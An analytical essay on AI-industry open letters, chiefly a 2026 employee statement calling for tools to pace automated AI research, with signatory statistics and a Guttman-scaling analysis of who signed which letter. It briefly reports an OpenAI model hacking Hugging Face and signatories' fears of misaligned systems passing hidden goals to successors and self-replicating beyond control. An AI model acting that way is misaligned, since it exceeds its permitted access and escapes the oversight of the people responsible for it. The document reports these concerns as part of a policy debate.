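They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, but wrote on the statement's website that the world "may need the option to buy time". Some reporters missed the difference. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow development.

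Signing this statement therefore committed people to much less than signing FLI's. Someone who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could still sign if they wanted the option to be available.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If the systems do this well, each one helps to build a better successor, which then does the research faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It had partly begun by the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads base model training there, commented under the statement that the models did more of the work every month.

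The signatories feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also feared that a system might have goals its developers did not intend, and could pass them on to its successors before anyone noticed. David Krueger, who had proposed the extinction statement, said it was "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that "isn't clearly aligned" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

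Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* took its title from game theory's standard account of why rivals can't easily slow down alone. Suppose two companies would both be better off if both slowed down. Each still has a reason to race, because it will get ahead if the other slows and avoid falling behind if the other races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had both slowed down.

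A promise to slow down solves this only if each company can check that the other is keeping it, so the signatories wanted a government involved. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to. Countries face the same problem, but there is no government above them to enforce a deal.

### The first day's list

Of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's copy of the launch list, 267 were anonymous. All but 18 worked for four companies.

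| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share who stayed anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About a quarter | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | About a sixth | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | About a third | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | About a fifth | No estimate |

The estimates in the last column are by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quoted. That evening, when the list had grown slightly, Trask searched it for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Those counts are unreliable because they can include contractors and former employees, which would make the true shares higher, and they leave out employees without a profile.

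The 1.9 per cent figure for Google is less reliable. Trask divided the number of signatories by about 10,200, apparently the staff of Google DeepMind, but some signatories worked elsewhere in Google, including a security chief in its cloud business. The figure is probably too high for DeepMind and much too high for Google as a whole, which employs many times more people.

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by the end of the first day, though some may not have heard about the statement yet. The total number of signatories reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, and 1,386 by mid-September. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, of whom far more than 4 per cent had signed.

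The turnout was still large compared with earlier statements. The extinction statement of May 2023 had 63 names from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while the pacing statement began with 1,054. This comparison overstates the increase, because the companies had grown and the Center for AI Safety had published only the 2023 signatories it considered prominent.

The anonymous signatures are relevant to another explanation for 2025, that employees wanted to sign FLI's statement but feared for their careers. Nearly a quarter of the pacing statement's signers withheld their names, so many of them saw some risk in being public. But if they had mainly feared their employers, anonymity should have been rare at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, and it was more common there than at OpenAI. Some signers may have been more worried about strangers online or a future employer. Google's high share of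 anonymous signers fits fear of the employer better, since Google was not reported to have endorsed the statement. But Meta was not reported to have endorsed it either, and only about a fifth of its signers stayed anonymous.

### Signers who had declined the ban

Dario Amodei signed as chief executive of Anthropic. The company said in its endorsement that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed as individuals, and both ran research that these tools might one day slow down. Zhao commented that society "might not be ready" for the speed of progress.

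Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had found FLI's 2025 statement too vague, signed the 2026 employee statement. It is also vague, since it doesn't define "pace" or describe the tools. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but commented that people would need "much more clarity" on what pacing meant. Vagueness alone can't have kept Barak from signing FLI's statement, although it matters less in a request to develop something than in one to forbid something.

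Dean Ball is the most surprising name. He had attacked FLI's statement because he feared the power of whoever enforced a ban, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he didn't know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing it "would be negligent". He evidently did not object to slowing AI in all circumstances, but he may yet oppose whatever governments design, because an organisation that could slow every frontier company would need some of the power he had warned about.

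Vie McCoy of OpenAI gave the most direct evidence for why someone might decline the earlier letters and sign this one. McCoy opposed stopping AI and promised to fight a permanent pause, but called this the first letter of its kind that was "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government to do something the companies could not do on their own.

These cases favour the second explanation, that some people who would not support a ban would support a coordinated slowdown if it became necessary. They don't show how many would have signed the same text in October 2025, because opinions had since shifted. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic commented that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions. A serious security incident at OpenAI that month may also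 have led more people to sign, although only one of the 70 comments on the first day's list mentioned it.

Employers' approval probably helped as well. Employees who signed FLI's statement had opposed their employer's stated goal, but those at Anthropic or OpenAI who signed the pacing statement were agreeing with their company's official position. Axios reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* named two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, among the organisers, so the statement did not come from staff alone.

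### From "slow down soon" to "this may do harm"

David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll, who prepares for misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and wanted that choice to be available.

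Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, thought pacing was heavy-handed and might never be necessary. She wanted people to design it carefully in advance because nobody could design it well during a crisis.

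Other signatories doubted that a slowdown would help. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it "could do more harm than good" without proper care. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted governments with technology this powerful.

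The signatories disagreed about what slowing down meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move more of their effort into safety research, and wrote that this did not mean slower research and development. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wanted binding regulation immediately and worried about jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw the statement as a way to create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

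Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is true of Hadfield and McCoy but not obviously of Clyde or Bennett. Nobody can tell which view was more common, because only about 6 per cent of the signatories commented, and people with strong opinions or reservations had the most reason to comment.

### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

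Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He went through the statement clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. The signatories began by writing that AI could help create a much better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

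He praised the sentence about losing control of rapidly improving systems. He mainly objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought an ordinary reader would think of recent security failures, while a signatory might mean machines that copied themselves, built their own factories and crowded out humanity. He also saw no use in "security measures" once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

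Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version on the merits and would have liked a stronger opening too. But he thought "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. "Pace" avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown", and a request to prepare was easier to accept than a request to act. He thought the organisers had left the risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose", so that people could sign without endorsing a particular theory of the danger. Soares read a phrase about building on existing monitoring as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz thought it was there to appeal to the White House.

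Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. Sawyer and Moore had doubts even about pacing, and they probably wouldn't have signed a call to prepare to stop. But his defence concedes much of Soares's criticism. If the organisers chose the words so that people with very different fears could sign, the list can't show how many of them feared extinction. It is better evidence that people who build AI expect it to speed up and don't trust competition to keep it safe.

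### "They could just stop"

The Next Web collected objections from people outside the companies. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but they did not explain how to persuade China to join.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company leaders who had signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable answer to a demand for a long halt, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training that July, so a company could evidently stop for a while. Schulman, who signed, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

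Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones. The statement contains no licence, fee or threshold that would exclude them, though a government could add one when it designed the tools. OpenAI's part in the drafting makes the suspicion more reasonable. But that motive explains less about why hundreds of engineers and researchers signed, some of whom, such as Krisciunas, said they opposed rules that favoured established companies.

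One commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would work, arguing that employees can influence their managers but not US foreign policy. The commenter compared the employees to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons after helping to build them. Another commenter, who sometimes talked to policymakers, replied that officials often don't know which problems are important and that a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

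### The missing chief executives

Altman did not sign the statement that he said his company had helped to word. The day after it came out, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials, and that this was in everyone's interest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign either. Two weeks earlier he had proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen body to test models before release, and Axios reported that its voluntary reviews might later become binding. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, was not on the first day's list but had signed by September.

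Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only major American developer conspicuously missing. Musk gave no reason at the time.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now, because work on preventing the risks could not keep up. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz was surprised by Musk's support and said he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

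By September, if not earlier, the three men absent in July did not oppose slowing AI. But Mark Zuckerberg was still resisting a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), even though 62 of his employees had asked for the means to carry one out.

The leaders who agreed with Amodei did not promise to stop. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, including badges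 and laptops. That would help outsiders check whether a company was slowing down, but the companies still had to agree on a definition of slowing down.

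## The same people across the statements: do the signatures form one scale?

Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement. Sam Altman signed only the extinction statement, and Yann LeCun signed none of the three. These records could be placed on a single scale of worry about AI, with Bengio at the top, Altman in the middle and LeCun at the bottom. Elon Musk doesn't fit on that scale, because he signed the pause letter but neither of the others. Guttman scaling, a method from the social sciences, is a way to check how well a single scale fits the signatures.

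### Nineteen signature patterns

In the table, "declined" means the person refused to sign or publicly opposed the statement. "Absent" means only that no signature is known, so it includes people whom nobody asked to sign.

| Person | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
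| Emad Mostaque | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Tristan Harris, Center for Humane Technology | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Signed | Signed | Declined |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Signed | Unclear | Declined |
| Sam Altman | Signed | Declined | Declined |
| Dario Amodei | Signed | Declined | Absent |
| Demis Hassabis | Signed | Absent | Absent |
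| Bill Gates | Signed | Absent | Declined |
| Steve Wozniak | Absent | Signed | Signed |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Absent | Signed | Signed |
| Steve Bannon | Absent | Signed | Absent |
| Albert Wenger, venture capitalist | Absent | Signed in 2026 | Absent |
| Elon Musk | Absent | Declined | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Declined | Absent | Declined |
| Andrew Ng | Declined | Absent | Declined |
| Timnit Gebru | Absent | Absent | Declined |

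The pause signatures appear in *List of Signatories in the Letter*, the blogger's early copy. The extinction signatures appear on the Center for AI Safety's own list, except for Mowshowitz's, for which the only source is his own statement. Most of the names for the 2025 statement come from Hardin's press release and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Mowshowitz wrote that he had signed it and quoted Harris saying the same. He also named Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares as a signer but did not mention Yudkowsky, so it is unclear whether Yudkowsky signed.

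The table lists Altman, Amodei and Musk as having declined the 2025 statement because Max Tegmark said he had invited the head of every American frontier company. If he was wrong about any of them, that entry should be "absent". The table has 28 missing signatures, and only 12 of those are known refusals.

### What one scale would require

Suppose a teacher tests pupils on addition, multiplication and long division. If the tests differ only in difficulty, a pupil who passes one test will also pass any easier one. The teacher needs to record only how many tests each pupil passed, because a score of two must mean addition and multiplication. A set of questions that works like this is a Guttman scale, named after Louis Guttman, the social scientist who described the method in 1944. Perfect examples are rare, but researchers have found approximate ones in religious practice and in ownership of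 household appliances.

For open letters, the strength of a statement takes the place of difficulty. If the three statements differ only in how strongly they respond to the danger, anyone who signs a stronger one will also sign every weaker one. Each person can sign or not sign each statement, so there are eight possible patterns. A single scale permits only four: no signatures, the weakest statement alone, the weakest two, or all three.

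To apply the test, we have to order the statements by strength. The extinction statement is clearly the weakest, since it includes no call for action. The pause letter is plausibly the strongest, because it would have immediately stopped work that identifiable companies were about to do. The superintelligence statement is stronger than the extinction statement, but it would prohibit something that did not yet exist. Mowshowitz pointed out that its most vocal opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. By their own forecast, any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly have affected AI development in that time.

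The superintelligence statement could also be put last, because the pause could have ended after six months, whereas the prohibition has no end date and might become permanent. A company founded to build superintelligence would lose more from the prohibition than from a pause, though the reverse is true of a company that depends on next year's model. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, Wenger described the 2025 text as a call for "a pause on the development of superintelligence" and grouped it with other pause appeals, so he doesn't seem to have thought of it as a milder request.

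On balance, the order extinction, superintelligence, pause is better, at least for judging what people would have had to give up under each text when they signed it. Fourteen of the nineteen people then have a permitted pattern, including Yudkowsky, who fits whether or not he signed in 2025. Musk, Wozniak, Harari, Bannon and Wenger do not fit. Nobody in the table has the remaining pattern, signing the extinction statement and the pause letter but not the superintelligence statement. It would suit someone who feared extinction and would accept a short halt but thought a ban without an end date went too far.

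### A worked example

To measure how well people fit a scale, we count the fewest entries we would have to change to give everyone a permitted pattern. In the next table, 1 means signed and 0 means not signed, whatever the reason.

| Person | Extinction | Superintelligence | Pause | Nearest permitted pattern | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Hinton | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |
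| Mowshowitz | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |
| Altman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 |
| LeCun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Gebru | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Musk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Wozniak | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |

Musk would fit if he had not signed the pause letter, and Wozniak would fit if he had signed the extinction statement. Each of these changes counts as an error. Guttman's measure of fit, the coefficient of reproducibility, is 1 minus the errors divided by the number of entries:

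1 − 2 ÷ (8 people × 3 statements) = 1 − 2/24 ≈ 0.92

These eight people meet the common rule of thumb that 0.90 is good enough, but the coefficient tends to be high when there are only three statements. Every forbidden pattern is a single change away from a permitted one, so even if all eight people had forbidden patterns, there would be only eight errors and the coefficient would be 0.67. If each person had tossed a coin for every signature, on average half of them would have a forbidden pattern, which gives 0.83. Eight coin-tossers would score at least as high as these eight people about one time in seven.

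The signatures also fit a scale almost as well in the reverse order, with the pause letter as the weakest statement and the extinction statement as the strongest, though that order is hard to believe. Musk and Wozniak then fit, but Hinton, Mowshowitz and Altman do not. The errors rise from two to three, and the coefficient falls only to 0.88.

The choice of people matters even more. Replacing Musk and Wozniak with Russell and Hassabis would make the fit perfect. Keeping the original eight and adding Susan Rice, Glenn Beck, Mike Mullen and Mary Robinson, who are known to have signed only the 2025 statement, would produce six errors in 36 entries and lower the coefficient to 0.83, the same as for coins. All these people are in the public eye because they signed something or refused publicly, and they are not a random sample of any larger group.

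A random sample would bring a different problem. Among a thousand adults chosen at random, hardly anyone would have signed any of the statements. Nearly all would have the permitted pattern of no signatures, so the coefficient would be close to 1, even though we would have learned nothing about what they thought of AI.

Among the signatories of the 2025 statement, the imbalance runs the other way. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement, while the Center for AI Safety displayed about 690 names on the extinction statement in October 2024. At most about one in a hundred of the 2025 signatories can be among those 690. All the others signed a stronger statement without appearing under the weaker one, so the coefficient for the whole group would be about 0.67, almost the lowest possible. It would be this low mostly because the center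 displayed only people it considered prominent. The example with eight people therefore illustrates the method, and its coefficient of 0.92 is not a finding about AI experts.

### Musk and the company he founded

Musk is the hardest person to fit into the scale, because he signed what looks like the strongest statement, the pause letter, but neither of the weaker ones. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, shortly before the letter came out, and he announced it that July, before the proposed six months had passed. This didn't break the letter's terms, since the labs had never agreed to pause and xAI had no model stronger than GPT-4 to stop training. But as xAI grew, signing a later statement would have conflicted more with his business interests.

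According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, developing a cutting-edge model now costs several billion dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. One is Musk's xAI, which built two huge data centres in record time. A pause in March 2023 would have stopped training at other people's companies, but by October 2025 Musk would have been asking for a prohibition that applied to his own.

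A cynical reading is that Musk signed the pause letter to hold back OpenAI while he prepared a competitor, and the competitor's date of incorporation fits that. But he says he never expected anyone to agree to the pause, so he may have wanted everyone to stop and been preparing to compete if they didn't. We can't tell from the signatures which is true. Either way, we shouldn't infer that he became less worried between 2023 and 2025, since in September 2026 he publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down.

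### Wozniak, Harari and the statement they skipped

Wozniak and Harari signed both FLI texts but not the CAIS extinction statement. Fortune noted Wozniak's absence the day CAIS released it. Perhaps he didn't sign because he worried more about bad actors than about extinction. That would not have kept him from signing the 2025 statement, because its introduction listed extinction last among several concerns.

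That explanation does not work for Harari. When he compared AI to an alien fleet, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), he added that the aliens "might also enslave or even exterminate us", so he had no obvious objection to a sentence about the risk of extinction. Perhaps CAIS, which gathered its first names through personal contacts, never reached him, or perhaps he saw the statement and did not get round to signing it. Either could also be true of Wozniak, which weakens the explanation for his absence.

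If an absence may be an accident, we could treat it as a missing answer rather than a no. For the eight people in the worked example, this removes the six entries marked "absent" and leaves 18 of the 24. Wozniak then fits, because his two known answers are both yes. Musk still doesn't fit, because he signed the pause letter and, if Tegmark is right, turned down the superintelligence statement. One error in 18 entries gives 0.94. Bannon and Wenger would also fit, so Musk would be the only exception among all nineteen people. How well the scale works depends largely on what we assume about people who said nothing.

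### Hinton and Mowshowitz: two routes to the same pattern

Hinton and Mowshowitz both signed the extinction and superintelligence statements but not the pause letter, as we would expect of people who are worried but find a pause too strong. But Hinton's reason may have been his job. FLI published the pause letter while he still worked at Google, and Fortune reported that he had refrained from criticising any company while employed there. By the end of May he had left, and his name was first on the list of people who signed the extinction statement.

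His job may not have been his only reason for not signing the pause letter, since FLI kept it open for signatures and he could have added his name after leaving. By the time he signed any statement, he had also changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. He would fit the scale whether or not he had signed the pause letter. But if he didn't sign it because he worked at Google, his signatures are no evidence that it was a stronger statement than the one he signed in 2025.

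Mowshowitz is much better evidence for the scale, because he objected to how much the pause letter demanded. He called it "absolutely, 100% a call for a widespread regime of prior restraint" on new frontier models, meaning developers would need permission to build them. He signed the 2025 statement on the understanding that it was not a call to pause now. In July 2026 he wrote that until an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face that month, he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing it were poor. But he would have wanted labs to move resources into safety work. His position on a pause seems to have stayed much the same for three years.

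But Mowshowitz later regretted having welcomed the letter because of the backlash and because he thought it had "weakened the impact of the superior CAIS letter". The second reason is a judgement about politics, and neither has much to do with the letter's strength. Someone equally worried, and equally doubtful about a pause, might have signed in March 2023 because they expected the publicity to help.

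### Wenger's late signature

Albert Wenger, who writes the blog Continuations, and his wife, Gigi, signed the superintelligence statement long after its launch. His post about signing is undated, but in another post from the same week, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he mentions that Xi Jinping would visit the United States in September. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) expected a summit between Trump and Xi on 24 September 2026. Wenger therefore signed in 2026, before September and probably that summer.

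The couple had held off from calling for a pause because they hoped the frontier companies would get better at making AI do what people intend and society would use the time to prepare. Wenger wrote that over the previous month it had become clear that AI's abilities had moved "way beyond what anyone is prepared for". He wanted to buy time before AI systems began improving themselves in earnest.

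Guttman's method assumes that everyone answers the same questions under roughly the same conditions. The three statements appeared over 31 months, and people can still sign the last one, whose text has not changed since October 2025. A ban on superintelligence sounded remote to many people in 2025 and much less so by the following summer, so a signature could mean different things depending on when a person signed.

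Wenger's second post also suggests why he found a slowdown realistic. He proposed that the United States and China limit how much data centre capacity each adds, and check on each other as countries do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each government would declare its largest data centres, which are visible from space and give off heat. Inspectors would visit them and track advanced chips, which come from only a few suppliers. He also thought a slowdown would benefit the companies, because their customers were years from making full use of existing models and the cost of racing kept growing.

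Someone who shared all of Wenger's fears but thought such inspections were impossible might have signed nothing. So a low position on the scale can reflect pessimism about governments rather than confidence about AI.

### LeCun, Gebru and Yudkowsky

LeCun and Gebru signed none of the statements, so both score zero. LeCun thought the danger was remote, while Gebru thought AI companies were already doing serious harm. Gebru would have signed a call to make developers disclose what data they use and answer for what their systems produce. LeCun might have accepted some of these requirements for finished products, but he would have resisted extending them to research.

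A scale of worry about extinction could correctly place both of them at the bottom, but it would not measure how much people want to restrain AI companies. Gebru wanted far more restraint than Altman, who scores higher. Guttman scales usually work for narrow subjects such as arithmetic, but "concern about AI" covers at least two subjects that people often treat as one.

Yudkowsky poses a different problem. The scale treats a refusal as a sign of less alarm, but he refused the pause letter because it asked for too little. His pattern fits the scale only because the method counts his refusal the same way as Altman's. By signatures alone, Bengio and Mostaque appear more alarmed than Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to shut down large training runs worldwide.

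In the psychologist Clyde Coombs's unfolding model, people accept the statements closest to their own position and reject those too far away on either side. The model explains Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the pause letter if we assume his position was well beyond it. But the extinction statement would then be even further from his position, and he signed it. Unfolding doesn't quite work here because the extinction statement contains no request that he could reject as too weak.

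### What else would have to be measured

Sorting people by how much they trust companies would separate several whom the scale puts together. LeCun expected the people who build advanced AI to be able to make it safe, whereas Gebru wanted outsiders to have power over them. Trust in companies also divides people who fear extinction. Altman and Amodei thought their own companies should be among those building the most powerful systems, but many signers of the 2025 statement thought nobody should build them.

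Trust in governments is a separate matter, because a person can distrust both companies and governments, as Dean Ball did when he opposed the prohibition. He and Wenger both took seriously the possibility that people might soon build superintelligence, but Wenger imagined a prohibition enforced by inspectors counting chips, while Ball imagined that it would create a cartel.

The consequences of signing also vary, even for a single person, as they did for Hinton before and after he left Google and for Musk as xAI grew. Wenger called signing a petition "a small act without any immediate consequences". That was true for him as an investor with a blog, but an engineer whose employer intends to build superintelligence could reasonably disagree. Such consequences don't deter everyone, since Mostaque signed the first two statements while he ran an AI company.

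Three signatures can't measure all of this. If we divide people only into high and low on worry, trust in companies, trust in governments and how much they would lose by signing, there are 16 kinds of person. Three signatures allow only eight patterns, so some people who differ in important ways will look identical. More letters would help only if they covered different issues. A fourth letter calling for a slightly longer pause would mostly sort people by worry again, whereas one calling for AI companies to pay for the harm they cause would separate Gebru from LeCun.

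Asking people directly would be simpler. Researchers could survey everyone who presented work at a large AI conference in a given year, most of whom probably signed none of the three statements and have never had to explain why. They could ask whether respondents would accept international inspectors in data centres, whether they trust any company to build superintelligence, whether anyone had invited them to sign, and whether their employer would have minded.
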